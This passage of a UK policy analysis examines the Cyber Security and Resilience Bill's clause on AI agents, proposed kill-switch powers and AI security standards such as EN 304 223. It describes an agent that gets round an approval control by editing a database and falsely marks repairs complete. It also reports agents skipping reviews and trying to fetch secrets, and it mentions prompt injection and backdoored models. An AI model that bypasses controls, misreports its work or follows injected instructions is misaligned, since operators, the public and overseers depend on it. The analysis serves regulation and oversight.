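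If the water company runs a foreign developer's open-weight model on an isolated network, the main remaining risk is that the developer, or the state behind it, trained a backdoor into the model. No reliable test can rule that out, so a minister would have to base the decision mainly on how much they trust the developer.

Some MPs wanted the Bill to go further. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) includes a proposed new clause that would require a review, within six months, of the risks from regulated bodies that foreign states own or control. Another proposed clause would have required a digital sovereignty strategy to address foreign interference and reliance on foreign technology. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that MPs rejected the strategy proposal by 255 votes to 77.

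### The clause on AI agents

The Bill had been in Parliament for eleven months before the government added a clause on AI agents. Narayan had already said in his statement of 12 October 2026 that ministers were considering how to protect essential services against AI cyber attacks and loss of control. He gave three examples of what the regime might cover: identifying and reporting near misses, reducing AI-driven risk across organisations, and understanding AI incidents well enough to share lessons from them.

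The government tabled its amendment a week later, on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's purpose as helping the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and consultation with industry would follow. The government also proposed to restrict sharing information abroad to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States, where several leading AI developers are based.

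Accounts of the powers differ. In the opinion article *Cyber security*, Miller, technology chief of the security company HelmGuard, presents the clause as a way to gather information after an incident caused by "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes much wider powers, under which ministers could examine AI companies and their products, order developers to carry out tests, and penalise any that refused.

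Both descriptions could be right, since a power to investigate an incident is of little use if nobody can examine the model involved. The timing of inspections is important. The clause will rarely affect most AI companies if ministers can inspect only after an incident, but it could become a general system of AI supervision if regulations allow routine inspections.

#### What "loss of oversight or control" could mean

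Oversight and control can fail separately, and the word "or" means that either failure is enough. An operator has oversight if it knows what the agent is doing, and control if it can direct or stop the agent. A company that watches an agent delete files but cannot stop it has lost control but still has oversight. If a company's monitoring fails, it has lost oversight, although it may still be able to switch the agent off.

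Miller points out a gap in this wording, since "you can’t lose oversight you never had". Read literally, the clause would cover a company whose monitoring broke down but not one that never installed any. A regulator or court would probably resist a reading that rewards the more careless company. The regulations could remove the doubt by mentioning the absence of oversight as well as its loss.

It is also unclear whose control counts. If a criminal uses an AI agent to break into a hospital and the agent does what the criminal wants, no one has lost control of it, because the hospital never had control. The AI-powered ransomware that the NCSC expects by 2028 would therefore probably fall outside the clause, although the hospital would still have to report the attack under the ordinary rules.

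It is less clear whether prompt injection counts as a loss of control. If a hidden sentence in a supplier's manual makes the water company's assistant cancel repair orders, the assistant is still running under the company's account, and staff can still switch it off. But most people would say the company has lost control, because the assistant is following someone else's instructions.

#### One case inside the clause and one outside

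Suppose a water company tells an AI agent to reduce its backlog of repair orders. The agent needs an engineer's approval to cancel an order, but it finds it can edit the database directly and marks every order as complete. Several pumps fail over the following week, and 40,000 homes lose water.

The clause should clearly cover this incident, because it happened at an essential service and the agent caused it by getting round the control that the company relied on. Investigators would want the company's logs to see how the agent reached the database. They would also want the developer to test whether the same model does this elsewhere, because other water companies may have given it a similar task. The clause adds most at this second step, since the ordinary rules would only give the regulator a report from one company.

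Miller describes a real case in which HelmGuard monitored its own agents and found that they had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and brought in unapproved software. One agent tried to fetch secrets from HelmGuard's live systems, but the company's defences stopped it. No incident followed, so according to Miller any report would have been voluntary.

HelmGuard does not run an essential service, but the result would be the same at a water company with equally good defences. The two agents behaved similarly, but the government would learn only about the one that succeeded.

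### Objections to the AI provisions

#### Too little is settled

When Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, pressed the minister in the November debate to give an example of an incident that would fall under the clause, he replied that he might need to answer by letter. This exchange proves little about the clause's legal effect, but an operator may have only a day to decide whether an incident qualifies, and it would have good reason to worry if the minister in charge could not think of an example.

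The government plans to settle the details in regulations after consulting industry. There is a reasonable case for this, because agents are changing quickly and ministers can amend regulations much faster than an Act. That argument is stronger for technical requirements than for the clause's basic trigger. Parliament could have decided in 2026 whether near misses count and whether an organisation can lose oversight it never had.

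Smith also objects that Parliament had too little time to examine the clause. It appeared a week before the Lords report stage, and the Lords committee that examines delegated powers had already published its report on the Bill in July. Smith expected the report stage to be the only real chance for scrutiny in either House, but MPs also got a late chance in the November debate.

#### Foreign companies

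The clause would apply to AI companies anywhere in the world. Smith argues that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, and that companies facing more rules may release their models later in the UK or not at all. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI showing that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the US.

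These figures show that delays are a problem, but they don't directly measure the effects of the clause, which did not exist when the researchers counted the delays. Delays also matter more to some users than others. A security team may want the newest model at once to look for flaws before attackers find them. The water company, which can change its plant systems only during planned outages, would lose little by waiting a month.

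Other parts of the Bill also apply to foreign companies. Travers Smith points out that it covers data centres and other newly regulated companies that provide relevant services in the UK, wherever they are established. If ministers had limited the AI powers to British companies, they would have missed almost every general-purpose model that British infrastructure uses. Smith's own point about dependence on foreign models supports this.

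Smith goes further and warns that the developer of an open-weight model could become a critical supplier if an energy company builds on the model. This seems unlikely if the company simply downloaded the model. The model would keep working even if the developer closed down, so the test for critical suppliers would be hard to meet. The risk is greater for a developer that also hosts the model or provides continuing support.

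Enforcement may be the bigger difficulty. A fine has little effect on a developer with no staff or assets in the UK, and a regulator cannot easily inspect an office in another country. Ministers would have more influence over the developer's British customers, which can stop buying from it.

#### Near misses

Miller argues that near misses involving AI agents are early warnings, and that anyone who deploys an agent should know what it did. His company works in AI security and would presumably benefit from stricter monitoring rules, but the principle has a long history in other fields. British aviation law, for example, requires airlines to report certain events that could have endangered an aircraft, even if nobody was hurt.

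A duty to report every near miss would be unworkable. Suppose a company runs 50 agents, each takes 1,000 actions a day, and one action in 1,000 breaks a rule:

50 × 1,000 × 0.001 = 50 near misses a day, or about 18,000 a year

That is roughly ten times the number of cyber attack reports the NCSC received from the whole country in the year to August 2026. A workable duty would need a threshold, for example covering only blocked actions that would have interrupted an essential service or exposed its credentials. HelmGuard's secrets case would probably meet that threshold, while a skipped code review would not.

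#### A "kill switch"

In September 2026 peers asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones promoted the idea, which became known as an AI "kill switch". A similar Commons proposal from June, UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, would have provided for "last-resort" powers and regular study of the causes of AI emergencies, including systems that "escape human oversight". Howse reported in early September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks.

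The effect of such a switch would depend on where the model runs. If a provider runs it, the government could order the provider to cut off British users. If the water company runs a copy on its own server, the order would have to go to the company. Nobody can switch off every copy of an open-weight model, because the government does not know who has them. The power would therefore work better against large commercial services than against criminals.

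Using the emergency power to shut down an AI model could also cause an outage. If 20 hospitals used the same model to schedule operations, a sudden shutdown would disrupt all of them, so a minister might hesitate until it was too late. The power is much more credible if operators have already practised working without their AI systems, and that practice falls under the ordinary security duties.

Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports a different criticism, that Britain also needs to reduce its reliance on foreign technology. A foreign government or company could withdraw a model from British users at any time, and a British power to switch models off would not prevent this. A domestic alternative would help with both problems, since operators could switch to it if their first-choice model became unavailable.

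#### Statutory powers for AISI

AISI currently examines unreleased models because their developers agree to it. Narayan said ministers had been working with the laboratories and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models. In December Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Neither statement describes a right that AISI could enforce.

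Giving AISI legal powers would protect that access if a company or the US government changed its mind. The main argument against doing so is that companies may share more with a partner than with an inspector and, if compelled, could hand over only what the law demands. They could also delay releasing their models in Britain. The agent clause may offer a compromise if ministers can require tests after an incident and ask AISI to carry them out. However, those tests would not help AISI find a dangerous flaw before release, when its work is most useful.

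#### A single regulator

Lord Birt argued for a single regulator in place of the sector bodies. The repair-order example shows why this is attractive. If the agent's model also failed at a hospital and a data centre, the reports would go to the Drinking Water Inspectorate, the health department and Ofcom, and none of them would necessarily notice the pattern.

The Bill keeps the sector regulators, which know the plants they supervise. It would let them recover the full cost of their work under the NIS Regulations, according to ADS, and this should help them hire specialists. The AI clause would also let central government gather information about agents across sectors. If ministers use that information to compare incidents and share the results with every regulator, they would get much of the benefit of a single body without the upheaval of creating one. Lord Birt's objection will still apply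 if they only collect the information.

### Whether the AI Code could count in enforcement

ADS reports that the government would publish a code of practice to give guidance on the NIS Regulations and the Bill's provisions. This code would be separate from the Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI. The Bill would not automatically give the AI Code legal force.

Ministers could connect the two by writing AI provisions into the new code or by telling operators to follow EN 304 223. The new code could have a similar legal status to the telecoms security code. Under rules that Parliament made in 2021, a network operator does not break the law just by departing from the telecoms code, but Ofcom and the courts must take the code into account where it is relevant. A water company that ignored an AI provision in the new code would then have to explain to its regulator how else it had managed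 the risk.

The sector regulators could do part of this without waiting for ministers. The NIS Regulations already require operators to consider relevant guidance, so the Drinking Water Inspectorate could issue guidance that names the standard. One code for every sector would be simpler for suppliers, who would otherwise have to read several versions.

Either route would bind the operator, not the company that built the model. Many of the duties in EN 304 223 fall on Developers, such as recording where training data came from and publishing hashes. A water company cannot perform those duties for its supplier, so it would have to require them by contract. The promised regulations on supply-chain risk could oblige operators to include such terms. A regulator could also designate the supplier as critical and supervise it directly, under whatever duties ministers had set.

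Ministers could adapt the standard by turning some of its recommendations into firm expectations for infrastructure, beginning with log analysis and the ability to restore a known good state. They could also require operators to be able to stop an agent immediately, which the ETSI standard does not.

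## How compliance is checked and how widely the standards are used

A regulator that told water companies to follow EN 304 223 would still need a way to check whether they did. A supplier can declare that its product conforms, a customer can check it under the terms of a contract, or an independent assessor can examine it.

### Who does the checking

Self-declaration is the cheapest method. The supplier of the pump assistant checks itself against the provisions and states on its website that it meets every "shall" that applies to it. It has an interest in interpreting words such as "proportionate" in its own favour. If a false claim persuaded the water company to buy, the company might be able to sue for misrepresentation, but it would first have to discover that the claim was false.

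A contract gives the customer more power, because it can require the supplier to hand over test results, admit an auditor and pay for failures. Few companies use this power. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which covered 2,112 businesses, found that only 11 per cent required their suppliers to have any security standard or accreditation. The figure for large businesses was 41 per cent, up from 21 per cent a year earlier. A large water company is therefore more likely than most firms to set such requirements, though it also needs staff who can judge the evidence its suppliers provide.

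Independent assessment is the least developed of the three. No UK scheme appears to certify products against the Code or EN 304 223, and no general public procurement rule appears to require compliance with either. The government has a precedent in Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme for basic controls such as firewalls and software updates, which it has required for some of its contracts since 2014. But Cyber Essentials certification does not cover how an AI model behaves. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, covers how an organisation runs its AI work, but not whether a particular detector withstands attack.

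In January 2026, ETSI was still developing TS 104 216, its companion specification on assessing conformity, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The first suppliers to claim conformity therefore had no agreed method for testing the claim.

At least some firms could do the testing. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) counts 111 AI security providers in the UK, up from 66 in a study the year before. They most often sell penetration testing (simulated break-ins), while services for the end of a system's life are more limited or experimental. Many of these firms also sell advice and tools, and a firm that designed the water company's defences should not certify them.

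An assessment also goes out of date. If a supplier updates its model every month and an assessor visits once a year, 11 of the 12 versions go unexamined. ETSI (2026) accepts that one-off audits are no longer enough for systems that keep changing, and has published a method for automated, continuous assessment, TS 104 008. Automation suits some checks well, such as comparing a model file with its published hash or re-running a fixed set of attacks after each update. It would be much less useful for deciding whether an operator had a good reason to choose a poorly documented model.

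### Evidence and paperwork

The difference between real evidence and paperwork is easiest to see in Provision 5.2.4-2, which requires records of where public training data came from so that a Developer can check whether the data includes a page that someone later reports as poisoned.

| What the Developer shows the assessor | What the assessor learns |
|---|---|
| A policy telling staff to record all data sources | Someone wrote a policy |
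| A list reading "Common Crawl, Wikipedia, public forums" | Roughly where the data came from, but not whether it included a particular page |
| A database with the address, date and hash of every page | Whether it included a particular page, if the database is complete |
| A live search for pages that the assessor picks | Whether the database works and staff know how to use it |

The policy is only paperwork, but the short list is harder to judge because it arguably satisfies the requirement. ETSI only recommends recording the address and date of each page, so an assessor who insisted on the database would be going beyond the standard. However, accepting the list would leave the assessor with almost no useful information after an attack.

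To check whether the database is complete, the assessor can draw 60 pages at random from the training data and look each one up in the database. If 5 per cent of pages have no record, the assessor has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one of them. If only 1 per cent have no record, the chance falls to about 45 per cent (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). A perfect result would show good record-keeping, but the data itself might still not be clean.

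This test requires access to the training data, which the developer of a commercial language model is unlikely to give to every water company that asks. But the developer might well give access to one assessor whose findings all of its customers could rely on. Third-party assessment is probably the only kind that can work for provisions like this one, but the standard recommends independent testers rather than requiring them.

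### How many organisations use the standards

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the Code or a figure for how many organisations conform to it or to EN 304 223. Three government surveys collected related data. The earliest, DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), took place a year before the Code and provides a rough baseline.

| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
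|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, January to February 2024 | 239 businesses using AI | "Specific cyber security practices or processes" for the AI they deploy | 40% had them, 47% did not, 13% were unsure |
| DSIT, August to December 2025 | Businesses using, adopting or considering AI (31% of all businesses) | Practices or processes to manage the risks of using AI | 24% had them, 38% planned them within a year, 31% had no plans |
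| DSIT, November 2025 to January 2026 | 50 AI security providers | Guidelines they refer to when creating or selling services | 50% named the Code, 48% named EN 304 223 |

The drop from 40 to 24 per cent does not show that practice got worse after the Code appeared. The 2025 question included firms that were only considering AI, which have less reason to have secured it. The 2024 sample deliberately included many medium and large businesses, its results were unweighted, and only 3 per cent of the firms called completed an interview. The 2025 figures are weighted to represent UK businesses, and they imply that about 7 per cent of all businesses (24 per cent of 31 per cent) had some security practices for AI.

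Even a "yes" in these surveys may not mean much. When the 2024 interviewers asked 150 firms what their practices were or would be, 27 per cent said "firewalls for AI" and 29 per cent did not know. Of all 350 firms in that survey, 39 per cent did not expect AI companies to build in any specific security features, and another 33 per cent were unsure. This makes it less likely that customers will enforce the standard through contracts.

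Awareness was much higher in the third survey, where 92 per cent of the security providers had heard of the Code and 86 per cent had heard of EN 304 223. But these firms specialise in AI security, and the sample is so small that each firm accounts for two percentage points. Their customers may be much less aware, as was the case with the government's related code of practice for software. That code was familiar to 81 per cent of software security providers, but to only 22 per cent of businesses in the breaches survey. Even among businesses that recalled any government cyber guidance, 46 per cent said they had done nothing in response.

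In late 2025, about nine months after the government published the Code, a large travel company told interviewers for the breaches survey that the government "needs to establish a standard [AI] framework". The company may have wanted something broader than the Code, or it may not have heard of the Code.

These surveys provide little information about infrastructure operators. The 2024 survey included 50 firms from energy, water, waste and transport, but only five had 250 or more employees. The breaches survey covers schools, colleges and universities but no other public-sector bodies, so it leaves out NHS hospitals and councils. A regulator would have to ask water companies directly to find out how many follow EN 304 223.

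### Does the standard reduce incidents?

No published study appears to show that following the Code reduces breaches. The 2024 survey was done before the Code existed. It found that 4 per cent of firms that had outsourced their AI development had suffered a breach through it, but there were only about 35 such firms, so the figure represents one or two of them.

Comparing incidents at firms that do and don't follow the standard would be misleading in at least two ways. Firms that secure their AI tend to be better at security generally, which would make the standard look more effective than it is. In the 2024 survey, 87 per cent of firms with AI-specific practices had a formal cyber security policy, against 72 per cent of all firms. But firms that follow the standard and read their logs will discover incidents that others miss, which would make it look less effective.

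A study could deal with the first problem by choosing at random which firms get help. The government could offer to pay for a group of firms that use AI to implement EN 304 223, help half of them this year and the other half next year, and compare the two halves in the meantime. Independent assessors would check which firms conformed. DSIT already runs a survey that follows the same medium and large organisations from year to year and examines how their security actions relate to incidents, so it already has some of what this study would need.

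AI incidents are still rare, so the study would have to be large. If 4 per cent of firms have an incident in a year and the standard halves this to 2 per cent, the study would need about 1,140 firms in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would need far fewer if it counted successful staged attacks instead. If testers could make 60 per cent of unaided firms' systems misbehave, and 40 per cent of aided firms', about 100 firms in each half would be enough. The count would also be complete, because the testers know about every attack, whether or not the firm notices it. Staged attacks would not prove that real attackers fail as often, but they would provide far better evidence than anything available now.

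### The precedent of consumer devices

The UK has once before turned a voluntary security code into an ETSI standard and then into law, for connected consumer products such as cameras, speakers and baby monitors.

| Step | Consumer devices | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary UK code | October 2018 | January 2025 |
| ETSI technical specification | February 2019 | April 2025 |
| European Standard | June 2020 (EN 303 645) | December 2025 (EN 304 223) |
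| Act of Parliament | December 2022 | None |
| Duties in force | April 2024 | None |

The government legislated after concluding that too few manufacturers were following the code by choice. The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 lets ministers set security requirements for these products, with fines of up to £10 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. A manufacturer can satisfy the requirements by meeting the corresponding provisions of the voluntary standard EN 303 645.

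The AI code has so far followed the same route as the device code, and it led to a European Standard in 11 months, compared with 20 for devices. If the remaining steps took as long as they did for devices, AI duties would come into force around October 2029. That date is extrapolated from one case, and other schemes have stayed voluntary. Cyber Essentials, for example, is still voluntary after 12 years, except for firms that want certain contracts.

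Ministers made only three of the device code's 13 guidelines compulsory: no universal default passwords, a published way to report flaws, and a stated minimum period for security updates. An inspector can check all three by buying the product and reading the manufacturer's website. EN 304 223 has a few provisions of this kind, such as those on vulnerability disclosure policies and hashes for model components. But checking the provisions that matter most for infrastructure, on withstanding attacks and limiting permissions, requires testing the system where it runs. If the AI standard became law in the same way as the device code, Parliament might leave these provisions voluntary and make only the easily checked ones compulsory.

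AI systems also differ from consumer devices in other ways. A camera reaches the shop mostly finished, so the law can put most of the duties on whoever makes, imports or sells it. The water company's assistant combines one firm's language model, another firm's software and the company's own documents, any of which may change within a month. If the model is open-weight, it has no seller to take on those duties. A large water company, unlike the owner of a baby monitor, also already has legal security duties under the NIS Regulations, so a new Act would have less of a gap to fill for infrastructure.

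The government also has not said that it intends to repeat the exercise. When it published the Code, it told Parliament about separate plans for "highly targeted legislation" on the most powerful AI systems. That legislation would not have covered a pump detector.

### What a firm must show in the EU and the United States

Unlike the UK texts, Article 15 of the EU AI Act is law. It will require providers of high-risk AI systems to make them resilient to attempts to alter their behaviour, including, where appropriate, data poisoning, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. This probably covers a model that sets a chlorine dose but not an assistant that looks up manuals.

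Even so, the EU also relies on self-declaration for these infrastructure systems and does not require an outside assessor. The provider checks its own system, compiles technical documentation and signs a declaration of conformity, and the authorities can penalise it if the declaration is wrong.

Following a harmonised standard gives a provider a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities presume a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. EN 304 223 is a European Standard but does not give this presumption. A harmonised standard must also be written in response to a request from the European Commission, and the Commission must publish its reference in the EU's Official Journal. ETSI mentions no such request in the foreword, includes no annex linking provisions to articles of the Act, and lists the Act only among references that are not needed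 to conform to the standard. Estonia's standards body gives "None" under directives or regulations in its catalogue entry for the standard.

The Commission asked two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the Act, and they have been drafting one on cyber security (prEN 18282). ETSI (2025) has mapped the Act against its own work programme. Scott Cadzow, who chairs the ETSI committee behind EN 304 223, describes this mapping in *Polish presidency AI workshop* as a way to identify gaps and the means to fill them. A British supplier can still use EN 304 223 to organise its evidence for the EU, since threat models, test results and data records will be useful under the Act too, but it will have to argue separately that they satisfy Article 15.

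In the United States, no general federal law requires a firm to show that its AI is secure. NIST publishes voluntary material, including a framework for managing AI risk and a classification of attacks on machine learning, both of which ETSI cites. In December 2025 it released a preliminary draft that applies its widely used Cybersecurity Framework to AI, and it has been developing "overlays" that adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular uses, such as agents. Federal agencies have to follow that catalogue, so the overlays could apply to AI suppliers through government contracts. A firm selling only to American water utilities might never have to show that its AI is secure, unless a customer or a state law required it.

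### Voluntary or mandatory

DSIT's industry allies support its argument that regulation would burden smaller firms. techUK backs the department's drive to get more companies to adopt EN 304 223, and Energy UK objected even to the word "should" in Ofgem's guidance.

In ETSI's announcement, Cadzow calls the standard a "common, rigorous foundation for securing AI systems", which is a reason to have a standard but not a reason to keep it out of law. ETSI can also add detail without waiting for Parliament. It has planned a report applying the standard to generative AI, with stricter specifications where necessary, but the report focuses on matters such as deepfakes and copyright, which will not help a treatment works.

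A private member's bill on AI, which the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced in 2023 and again in 2025, would require businesses that develop, deploy or use AI to open their systems to accredited independent auditors. The security writer Bruce Schneier made the economic argument for legal requirements in 2016, when he wrote about consumer devices after attackers used hijacked cameras and recorders to knock major websites offline. He argued that neither the buyer nor the seller of an insecure camera paid for the damage, so neither had a reason to fix it. The same argument applies to a water company that loses less from an outage than the households it supplies.

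In DSIT's 2026 survey, 70 per cent of security providers said client demand would help them expand their services, and 51 per cent said legislation would. Providers would profit from either, so their answers are weak evidence about what the public needs.

There is better evidence that customers can do much to spread a standard by requiring it of their suppliers. The share of large businesses requiring suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials rose from 10 to 26 per cent in a year, and the share holding it themselves rose from 21 to 35 per cent. Yet only 5 per cent of all businesses hold it, more than a decade after the scheme began. Voluntary schemes seem to work for large firms with demanding customers but not to reach most others.

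For infrastructure, the case for compulsion is stronger than the case against it, because the people who would suffer from a failure are not party to the contract and cannot choose another water supplier. But making all of EN 304 223 compulsory now would mostly produce policies and short lists of data sources, since much of the standard does not specify what counts as a pass. It would be better to start by requiring the largest operators to commission independent tests of any AI system that can affect their essential service, and to give the results to their regulator. This testing could begin before the meaning of "withstand" is settled, and the results would help to define it.
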